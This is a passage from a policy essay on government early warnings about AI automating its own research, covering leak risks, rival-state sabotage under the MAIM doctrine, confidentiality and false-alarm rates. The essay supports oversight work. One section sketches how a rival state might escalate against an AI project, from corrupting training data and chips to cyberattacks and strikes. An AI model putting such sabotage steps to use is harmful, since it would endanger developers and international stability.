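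Whether the race to automate AI research is decisive probably depends on the feedback loop. If the returns to research effort are above 1, a small lead can grow with each generation of models, which makes the race decisive, but if they are below 1, the lead matters less. A leak would then be most dangerous when a government most needs the warning.

A notice could also make rivals believe the race is more decisive than they had thought. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe such a change during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending. An official declaration that AI had doubled a company's pace might similarly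 persuade rivals that more money would bring predictable results.

Both models leave out some of the main dangers of a leak. They fix each side's capability at the start, so nobody can copy a method, steal a model or catch up by spending more. They also compare a race in which both sides' capabilities are public with one in which each side knows only its own, but a leaked notice would usually reveal one developer's position and leave the others hidden. The models explain why a leak might lead a close rival to neglect safety, but they can't show how likely that is.

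Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with older races, two of which resemble the problem of a leaked warning. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The US government had underestimated Soviet progress and had not made speed a priority. It then sped up its own delayed programme and launched a satellite less than four months later. Sputnik had shown that a satellite launch was possible, that the Soviet Union could do it and that the gap was small.

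In the other case the information was false. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would give up, but it sped up instead. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

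These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit its categories. Still, the missile race suggests that a vague leak could be worse than an accurate one. Rivals who heard only that a company had reached "recursive self-improvement" might imagine a much larger lead than METR's measurement implied. If a notice has begun to leak, publishing the measured figure and its uncertainty could calm rivals.

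### Would a rival state attack the project?

A state that doubts it can win the race might try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this threat already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tries to gain a monopoly on very powerful AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, because their survival would be threatened whether that state controlled the AI or lost control of it.

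A rival's attack could escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn what to target. The rival might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which the developer could mistake for ordinary bugs. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by physical strikes and, in the worst case, a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

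A warning about automated research would concern the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues consider most alarming. They use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research that runs entirely without people, and estimate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Anthropic's doubling, with people still involved, is far from that. But rivals would act on what they believed, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "rumors alone can spark fears". A notice should therefore state how much of the work people still do, in case a foreign government reads it.

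A warning might be safer if it left out any forecast of when full automation will arrive. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state watches a weaker one develop new weapons. In the model, the strong state's estimate of how long the work will take predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. By analogy, a warning that gave a date could be more provocative than one that reported only current ability, though the date is also what the government receiving it would most like to know.

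The size of the lead matters differently here than in the earlier models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use a technology before they have made it safe, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard usually waits until it has caught up before using the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. News of a large lead could therefore lead a competing company to give up but make a hostile state more desperate.

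Hendrycks and colleagues support their argument with analogies because there is little direct evidence. These include Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment, and the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not go ahead, which shows that a state can fear a rival's project and have time to attack it, yet decide not to.

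They also argue that more openness could make sabotage less likely. If inspectors could distinguish a dangerous research project from data centres that serve consumers, a rival would have less reason to attack out of suspicion. AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether each complied with an agreement, keeping the site's code secret. Chan and colleagues likewise propose norms between countries for reporting early-warning indicators. A government might then tell its rival about a crossing and explain it before the rival heard a distorted version.

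*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the balance would stay stable even so. If AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage in secret, the only threat left would be a missile strike. A state that learned from a leaked notice that a rival had crossed the threshold would then have to either accept it or risk a war.

### When silence gives the secret away

Keeping every notice secret would not remove the problem, because rivals can learn from what a developer stops saying. During the Second World War, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, was serving in an air reconnaissance squadron. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he looked for new research on uranium in his spare time and noticed that the articles had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that other countries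 had made the work secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb.

The Linda Hall Library's account adds that Flyorov found nothing on fission from Britain, the United States or Germany in the previous two years. The silence may have been less complete, since Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American and German scientists still published important fission results as late as 1942. But Flyorov's conclusion was right, and American scientists had begun to conceal some of their work around 1940.

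In 1942 Flyorov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the Soviet bomb project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the letter contained pages of calculations and a sketch of a possible bomb. Kurchatov did not reply, so Flyorov wrote to Stalin. On 28 September 1942, the State Committee of Defence ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, 1942).

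The missing articles may not have started the Soviet bomb project, because Stalin had other sources. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to a note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prodded Stalin to act, and the first programme was small. Kurchatov later complained that it had too little support. Flyorov's story is good evidence that an expert can detect a secret project from missing publications, but weak evidence that the inference changed what his government did.

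Flyorov could infer from the missing articles that a bomb project existed, but not how to build a bomb. He had to do his own calculations, and a leaked technical report could have spared him some of them.

AI companies could create the same kind of clue. If a developer that published its automation figures every few months suddenly stopped, competitors would probably guess that the figures had become more sensitive. A law that barred the developer from discussing a notice could make this worse.

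Even a sealed notice can reveal the secret if others learn that it exists. If a developer has to file only when its model crosses a threshold, anyone who learns of the filing knows that the model has crossed it. To prevent this, a law could require every large developer to file the same form on the same dates, whether or not anything had changed. Summaries under California's SB 53 already follow a quarterly schedule, so knowing that a company has sent one reveals little. A government could use regular filings for routine news and reserve urgent notices for changes that could not wait.

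### How much do rivals already know?

A leaked notice can do harm only if rivals learn something new from it. Companies already publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in November 2026 that they had reached thresholds for automated AI research. A competitor who obtained a private notice with the same facts would gain almost nothing.

OpenAI has published its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "despite its competitive sensitivity". It hopes the figures will help establish a shared measure of AI progress. OpenAI had paused some of its training in September and wrote that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. OpenAI evidently thought the benefits of showing rivals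 its position outweighed the drawbacks, at least for this measure.

A developer that can't tell what its rivals are doing may assume the worst and go faster than it would like. OpenAI's complaint also points to this danger, which a secret notice would not address. Armstrong and colleagues similarly warn in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

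Still, what companies publish voluntarily is an imperfect guide to what a mandatory notice would contain. Companies choose which figures to publish and can wait until a model is ready for release. A useful warning would come earlier, and might describe a model that rivals had only heard rumours about.

Rivals may also find an official notice more believable than a company's announcement, which they can dismiss as marketing, especially when the company is looking for investors. If false statements to the government carried a penalty, the same claim in a formal notice would be stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a press release might raise a doubtful rival's belief from 30% to 35%, while a formal notice could raise it past 40% and lead the rival to start.

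The concern that a leaked warning could speed up rivals applies mainly to governments and companies that still doubt the technology. The leading developers would learn more from methods, unreleased models and forecasts than from a warning, and the case for keeping those confidential is the strongest.

### Keeping a notice confidential

SB 53 already offers some protection. It exempts the summaries that developers send about internal use, along with reports of critical safety incidents, from California's public-records law, so a competitor or journalist can't get them through a records request. Federal freedom-of-information law also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and that exemption could cover much of a notice sent to a federal agency.

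These exemptions let officials withhold a document, but they do not protect it from a hacker or an official who leaks it. A classified channel would protect it better. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information could read the notice, on systems built to resist spies, and anyone who leaked it could face prosecution. But California can't classify a report under the federal system, so a developer would have to send the notice to a federal agency that could. Restricting who can read the notice would also make it harder to consult the outside experts who might best understand it.

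Classifying a notice would not protect the copies that stay with the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They thought that protecting a company against the most capable states could take years, and that many of its researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. A foreign intelligence service may therefore learn about a crossing from the company before any government receives a notice. The notice adds more to the risk that competitors find out, because they are less likely to have spies inside the company and might rely on a leak.

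Confidentiality also makes warnings harder to check. METR could point out that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration only because METR had also read the private version. If a developer had sent a similar assessment only to a government, outside researchers could not have questioned how the developer applied the threshold.

If a warning is kept secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on it. Officials who ignore a public warning have to explain themselves to reporters and legislators, but when the warning is secret, hardly anyone will know they had a chance to act.

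Dividing the notice in two could limit these harms. The developer would publish the date of the crossing, the measured speed-up and its uncertainty, and would give the methods and forecasts to the government and an independent evaluator in a confidential annex. METR's redacted November report followed a similar pattern, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

A time limit on the annex's secrecy could partly fix that. Details about a model lose much of their competitive value once the developer replaces it, which can happen within a few months. The developer could publish most of the annex after six months or a year, and ask the evaluator to approve a longer delay for any training method that rivals had not discovered.

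## Would false alarms make governments stop listening?

A confidential notice still has to convince the officials who read it, and they may have reason to doubt it. Models seldom cross a threshold, so most alarms will be false even if the assessments are fairly accurate.

### How many warnings would be false?

Suppose five developers each assess their models once a month, for a total of 60 assessments a year, and only one of those assessments involves a model that has crossed the threshold. Suppose each assessment has a 90% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 10% chance of reporting one when there is none. A government should expect 0.9 true warnings a year (1 × 0.9) and 5.9 false ones (59 × 0.1), so about 13% of the warnings would be true. If the crossing were equally likely to happen at any point in the year, officials would receive an average of about three false warnings before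 it.

Developers could use a stricter test or gather better evidence:

| Assessment | Detects a true crossing | Wrongly reports a crossing | True warnings a year | False warnings a year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 5.90 | 13% |
| Strict test | 50% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 46% |
| Better evidence | 90% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 60% |

Under the strict test, nearly half of the warnings are true, but the test misses half of the crossings. American tornado forecasters have made a similar trade. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill had not changed in recent years but that they had raised their threshold for warning. They issued fewer false alarms, missed more tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover.

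The comparison with tornadoes is limited because a model that falls just short of a threshold may have a successor that crosses it a few months later. Some of the 5.9 false warnings would therefore be early warnings, which a government that wanted time to prepare might welcome.

### When is a doubtful warning worth giving?

If a missed warning does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the break-even probability from the first section, F/(F + M), becomes 1/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 50, that is about 2%, so 50 of every 51 warnings issued at exactly that probability should prove false.

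The value of *k* also helps to choose between the tests. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the yearly harm is 5.9 + 0.1*k* with the loose test and 0.59 + 0.5*k* with the strict test, so the loose test does less harm whenever *k* is above about 13. Someone who thinks an unnoticed intelligence explosion would be a catastrophe should therefore prefer the loose test, even though most of its alarms are false.

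But this assumes that officials treat every warning afresh. Suppose instead that each false alarm lowers the chance that they will act on a later, true warning by an amount *d*. A false alarm then costs one unit for the disruption and a further *d* × *k* for the damage to the next warning, and the line moves up to

(1 + *dk*) / (1 + *k* + *dk*)

With *k* still at 50, a *d* of 2% raises the line from about 2% to 4%, and a *d* of 10% raises it to 11%. This calculation probably overstates the problem, since it assumes that a true crossing is sure to follow and that officials never regain their trust. Still, with a *d* of 10% the line never falls below about 9%, however harmful a miss would be, because if missing this crossing would do more harm, so would missing the next one. The case for frequent warnings therefore depends on how large *d* is.

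### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Each time the sirens sounded in Carnation, Washington, the mayor drove to a 20-acre evacuation site and waited for residents, but nobody came, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision. Stories like this are easy to find, but they don't show how many people would have responded to the first alarm.

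In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz describes his laboratory experiments on false alarms, in which people expected an electric shock and received three successive warnings before it. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz tried to separate a false alarm's effect on fear from its effect on protective behaviour by changing the instructions about when people could act. The distinction matters for governments because an official who feels less alarmed by a second warning may still follow the emergency plan.

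Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found that false alarms did not change what people did. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

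They also found that false alarms and the amount of notice had effects of about the same size on casualties. So the National Weather Service probably could not reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. If the same were true of AI, raising or lowering the threshold for a warning would achieve little, and only better evidence would help.

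Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and completed 804 interviews. They compared what people said they had done with the official false-alarm ratio in each county over three years.

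People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The estimates imply that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher goes with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

But residents did not seem to notice the false alarms. Nationally, 74% of tornado warnings over five years had been false, yet 65% of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Their ratings did not predict whether they took action, although the official false alarm ratio did. If people lose trust because they remember being misled, their ratings should have predicted action better than the official ratio. Repeated alarms may change habits without people keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that the analysis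 missed. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged considerable caution about the result.

An experiment can rule out differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to manage a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting on a night that froze brought a $5,000 penalty. Some participants received computer advice on when to salt, and the experimenters varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer advised salting. They analysed the choices of 354 people.

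The design matches the rule above. Failing to salt on a freezing night costs $4,000 more than salting, while salting on a mild night wastes $1,000. *k* is therefore 4, and the best line is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the detailed results:

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust with advice alone (1 to 6) | Average expected cost with advice alone | Average expected cost with advice and probabilities |
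|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | $1,042 | $997 |

In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people trusted the forecasts least, and made the costliest decisions, when the computer gave the most false alarms. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the two researchers knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They called the effect moderate.

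Cutting false alarms did not steadily improve the results, though. Raising the warning cutoff from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality in statistical terms. At 40%, people became less inclined to follow the advice, perhaps because the computer missed most freezing nights. The share of false advice had fallen only from 68% to 53%, while the number of missed nights had risen from zero to 11. A developer that waits for stronger evidence could likewise miss many crossings without making its remaining warnings much more reliable.

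Every group in the experiment received advice that was false more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a system that is nearly always right. It also didn't test a rate as high as the 87% of false warnings in the AI example. False alarms probably reduce the response to later warnings somewhat, but nothing in this research suggests that people stop responding altogether.

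### Are officials different from the public?

Evidence about trained professionals may be a better guide to how officials would respond to false alarms than evidence about households, because responding to warnings is part of an official's job. An official who receives a notice about automated research may also have weeks, a staff and the power to demand more information, while a resident deciding whether to go down to the basement has a few minutes and often nobody to ask.

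Air traffic controllers receive automatic alerts when two aircraft seem likely to come too close to each other. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts, of which 45% were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody answered, but controllers showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or reacting to them more slowly. They often told a pilot to change course before the alert sounded.

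Training does not always protect people in this way. In July 2012, three intruders broke into Y-12, a high-security nuclear site in Tennessee. They set off an alarm, but the guards ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month.

A likely reason for the difference is that controllers can easily check alerts themselves. They already watch the aircraft on a screen and judge the danger themselves, so a false alert takes only a glance to dismiss and adds little to what they know. A guard who has to walk to a fence to check each alarm has a reason to stop going after many false ones. Officials who cannot see inside an AI company are more like the guards, especially if they also lack the expertise to judge the evidence.

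Officials have other reasons to become doubtful. A family that shelters needlessly loses half an hour, whereas a minister who calls an emergency meeting or delays a popular product may have to defend the decision in public. But the people in these jobs change, and a new minister may never have received the earlier false alarms, though the civil servants advising them probably did.

Officials may also have trouble learning which alarms were false. After a tornado warning, everyone can see whether a tornado came. But a company's models could double the pace of its research for a year without causing any harm that outsiders would notice, and a government might then record an accurate warning as a false alarm. Even with tornadoes, people disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define one, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen,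 while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Officials reviewing the same AI warning could disagree in the same way.

### Israel's alerts before October 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received intelligence that Egypt was preparing to attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness anyway, at considerable expense. No attack came. In the autumn, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, and Zeira again thought war unlikely. On the night of 5 October, a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that war would begin the next day. Israel did not order a large call-up of its reserves until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

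One explanation is that the earlier alarm had made Israel's leaders reluctant to pay for another mobilisation. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, encouraged this view. He later claimed that he had provoked the earlier alerts on purpose, and quoted Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, as saying that they had led him to doubt the next one. Sadat had an obvious reason to credit his own cunning. But the tactic is sound, since an attacker who can easily cause false alarms can wear down the defence before the real attack.

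The Israeli commission that investigated the failure put much more weight on military intelligence's theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts who held this theory could explain away almost any troop movement. Zeira had also dismissed the danger in May, before that month's alarm turned out to be false, so the false alarm can't have caused his doubts.

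The two explanations can be combined. When no attack came in May, Zeira looked right and those who had taken the warning seriously looked too nervous. The false alarm may have done harm by raising the standing of the adviser with the wrong theory, more than by making anyone tired of warnings. Similarly, if a government takes precautions after an AI warning and nothing visible follows, the adviser who said that automated research was all hype could have more influence the next time.

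The May alarm may not have been false. Egypt may have intended to attack and then postponed, and some Israelis thought their own preparations had deterred it. A warning that leads to successful prevention looks just like a mistaken one, so a government that persuaded a company to slow down would also be unsure whether the slowdown had been necessary.

### GPT-2 and the reputation of AI warnings

AI has a well-known case of a supposed false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model for spam, fake news and impersonation. Headlines described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

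GPT-2 soon looked primitive, and critics have cited it ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products. The charge is partly unfair, because OpenAI had not claimed to know that the model was dangerous. It described withholding the model as an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. The uses it feared also became common a few years later, with much more capable models. OpenAI was warning early about a risk it could not rule out, but people remember the warning as a confident prediction that failed.

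Anyone who drafts a legal warning should expect journalists and politicians to shorten it in the same way. They will turn "we cannot rule out that our model has crossed the threshold" into "company says its AI has crossed the threshold", and they will remember the shorter version if nothing happens.

### Disbelief in the warner's motives

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic. In June 2026, he and Marina Favaro, the head of Anthropic's research institute, warned that AI systems might soon be able to design and train their own successors. They suggested temporarily slowing the most advanced development to give people time to deal with the consequences.

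The critics whom Outlook Business quotes did not bring up GPT-2, though they could have. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, listed Anthropic's warnings about nuclear-scale danger, lost jobs and the end of humanity, and complained that the company would "then race ahead anyway". He concluded that Anthropic wanted the government to save people from Anthropic. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI companies, called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric". He thought Anthropic did not want a pause and was trying to attract interest before selling shares to the public.

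Neither Sacks nor Marcus argued that an earlier warning had proved false. Sacks's list suggests some weariness with the number of warnings, but he complained that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words. Marcus complained that the company stood to gain from being heard. But Outlook Business also quotes Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, who found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even a short time before.

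False alarms and commercial interest make a warning less convincing in different ways. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A warning from an honest assessor, who warns 90% of the time when a model has crossed and 10% of the time when it hasn't, would raise that estimate to 50%. If the warning came from a company that likes the attention, and so warns 90% of the time when a model has crossed and 60% of the time when it hasn't, the estimate would rise only to about 14%.

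The official could reach that low figure on the first warning, before the company had raised any false alarms. A perfect record would help only slowly, because crossings are rare and hard to confirm. Confirmation from someone who did not share the company's interest would help much faster. A warning that required the company to give something up, such as by delaying a profitable model, would also help much faster, because a company is less likely to make that sacrifice for publicity.

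Officials have some reason to take a capability-triggered warning, sent privately to the government, more seriously than a public essay with the same content. The company files the warning because it is required to, as its rivals are, rather than to attract attention. It may also have a commercial reason not to file, because a notice could bring scrutiny.

Stronger evidence has not obviously changed the politics so far. In a letter published on 30 November 2026, after METR's report and Anthropic's declaration, Dario Amodei asked Congress to adopt five kinds of safety regulation. The conservative magazine National Review described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly" (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). That is weak evidence of disbelief, because a legislator can accept that AI research is speeding up and still think that Amodei's rules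 are bad, or that the company most likely to comply with them should not write them.

### Would a believed warning lead to action?

Some researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI doubt that even a disaster would prompt an adequate response. They argue that an event changes policy only if it comes early enough, happens suddenly, makes a strong impression and surprises people. People also have to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and someone needs to have a suitable policy ready.

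Their main example is a pandemic. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. If someone used AI to start one, investigators might never establish that AI had played a part, and governments might well respond by spending more on AI for medicine. The natural response to a cyberattack would likewise be to buy AI systems for defence.

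A notice about automated research would meet most of these conditions less well than a disaster would. It reports no deaths, the change it describes is gradual, and the companies have been predicting it for years. An official who fully believed the notice might conclude that the technology is useful and that the country should invest more in it. Reducing false alarms would not help in that case, because the official already believes the warning.

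The argument comes from people who think governments should act at once, and its conditions are their own judgement, not tested against many past events. It also concerns unexpected accidents and attacks, whereas the law can specify in advance who must do what when a legal warning arrives, so such a warning depends less on public shock.

### Which remedies would keep officials listening?

The best-tested remedy is to state the probability. In the road-salting experiment, some participants saw the chance of freezing as well as the computer's advice. When the computer advised salt at a 20% chance or more, adding the probability reduced the average expected cost of a decision by about $59. Having the computer advise salt only at 30% or more, without showing the probability, reduced it by only $16, which could easily have been due to chance. LeClerc also found that people who saw the probability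 followed the advice more closely and trusted the forecast slightly more.

An official can use a number in the same way. If a notice gives a 13% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, finding that it hasn't doesn't prove the notice wrong, and each department can choose how high the probability must be before it acts. A flat statement that the model has crossed the threshold doesn't give departments that choice, and one clear error can discredit it.

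AI developers' probabilities are harder to test than weather forecasters'. Forecasters can check a 30% chance of frost against thousands of past nights. A developer that gives a 30% chance of a crossing is judging something that has happened once or never, and it may choose the number with the consequences in mind. A government could ask several independent experts for estimates and report the spread. It could also record the warnings and check over several years whether about three in ten of those given at 30% were right.

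There is less evidence that explaining false alarms afterwards helps. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, recommends telling the public why false alarms occur and what forecasters do not know. This advice is sensible, but the note did not test it. When Trainor and colleagues interviewed people after the tornado warnings, those who saw false alarms as reasonable mistakes were no more likely to take action than those who saw them as unjustified, after adjusting for other differences. Persuading officials that an alarm was reasonable might therefore improve their opinion of the developer without changing what they do next.

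A laboratory study of a similar choice between acting and waiting also found little sign that explaining how a recommendation follows from the risks could replace stating the risks. Explaining an AI alarm would be harder still, because the evidence that justified it may be what the company most wants to redact. If the company is suspected of seeking publicity, an evaluator who has seen that evidence should give the explanation.

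The third remedy is to use different notices for "we cannot rule out a crossing" and "the model has crossed". A company that takes precautions under uncertainty, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, would send the weaker notice, which would still have been correct if the model turned out to be below the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-2 warning might have a better reputation if the public had understood it as the weaker kind.

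In the example with 60 assessments, the government would receive about 6.8 weaker notices a year, of which 13% would be true. Suppose an independent evaluator then examined each of those models with the same accuracy, detecting 90% of true crossings and wrongly confirming 10% of the rest. The evaluator would confirm 0.81 true crossings and 0.59 false ones a year, so about 58% of the stronger notices would be right. Officials would get few strong warnings and could take each one seriously. If the evaluator wrongly rejected a true crossing, officials would still have seen the weaker notice. This calculation is valid only if the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the developer's, which is optimistic if both rely on the same benchmarks.

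Developers could also end up issuing the weaker notice indefinitely. In February 2026, Anthropic already found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold it then used, and each later model was more capable. If every large developer reported for two years that it could not rule out a crossing, officials would have no reason to read the notices. Developers should therefore state in each notice what has changed since the last one and give their current estimate, so that a rise from 5% to 30% stands out.

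Officials should also respond to each notice in proportion to its reliability. Asking for the evidence and sending an evaluator causes little disruption, so a missed crossing might be 50 times as bad as a wasted visit, and a 2% chance of a crossing would be enough to justify the visit. Halting a company's research is far more disruptive. If missing the crossing were only four times as bad as an unnecessary halt, officials should wait to order the halt until the chance reached 20%.

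## Could governments understand a warning if they received one?

An evaluator's visit is useful only if someone in the government can interpret what the evaluator finds. Suppose a developer notifies the government that its model now leads half of the company's research, up from a fifth six months ago. The official who reads the notice trusts the company but can't tell whether it describes better office software or the start of an intelligence explosion.

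To interpret the claim, the official would need to know what the company counted and how the figure compares with its earlier figures and those of other companies. The official would also need a model of what is likely to follow, and colleagues with enough expertise to question the company's answers.

### Half of what?

A developer that says AI does "half of our research" could mean half of the tasks, the working hours, the experiments or the important decisions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites a small study that divided AI researchers' work into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. A model that ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the reports would cover three of the six. A model that chose the hypotheses, designed the experiments and read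 the literature would also cover three, but its developer would have handed over far more control over the direction of the research.

The claim also reveals little about how much faster the company is moving. Let *f* be the share of working time that the automated tasks used to take, and *s* how many times faster the model does them. If each task has to wait for the one before it, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

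1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of working time the automated tasks used to take | Speed-up if the model is five times as fast | Speed-up if the model is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 5 |

If the model took over the half of the tasks that people already did quickly, even an instant model would make the company only 25% faster. If it took over the slow half, the same notice could describe a company moving nearly three times as fast as before. The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the model's work, which reduces the gain, and the extra experiments a company might run once each one takes less effort, which could increase it.

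The official could learn more by asking for a random sample of a hundred recent tasks, with an estimate of how long each would take a person. The sample would also show what the company means by "leads". A company that counted every task where a model wrote the first draft would reach half much sooner than one using Anthropic's stricter definition.

### Compared with what?

The figure may have risen so steeply, from a fifth to a half, because the company changed its counting rules or moved staff to projects that suit its models. The older figure is a usable baseline only if the company applied the same rules both times. An evaluator could check this by re-rating a sample of the older tasks under the current rules.

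Comparing companies is harder. In its November letter to the British prime minister, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used different units for Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work, and that each OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agents' work daily. According to Inc. Russia, the letter also said that AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of Anthropic's research work. At the prices OpenAI charges developers, its agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

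If an OpenAI researcher also works eight hours, the agents supply about 86% of the combined hours. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, so the agents don't necessarily lead 86% of the research. The company in the imagined notice could therefore be well ahead of Anthropic and either behind, level with or ahead of OpenAI.

A government could avoid some of this confusion by running its own tests. The AI Security Institute already tests models on simplified AI research tasks. If it gave every developer's best model the same tasks, it could see whether one was unusually capable. The results would give officials figures that did not come from the developers, though they would not show how much research each developer had handed over to AI.

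The institute can compare only the models it can test. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released the model without sending it to the institute, the first time it had done so. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) said Anthropic had declined to submit it. Anthropic still gave the institute data for the November letter, so the institute had figures about the company's research even though it had not received this model.

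American law might eventually require companies to report more comparable figures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) relayed a Politico report that a reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. But the disclosures would be comparable only if the law also defined what companies had to count.

### Why experts disagree about what follows

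An official who understands the figures still has to judge what they imply about future progress. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half workshop on this in July 2025, with participants from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

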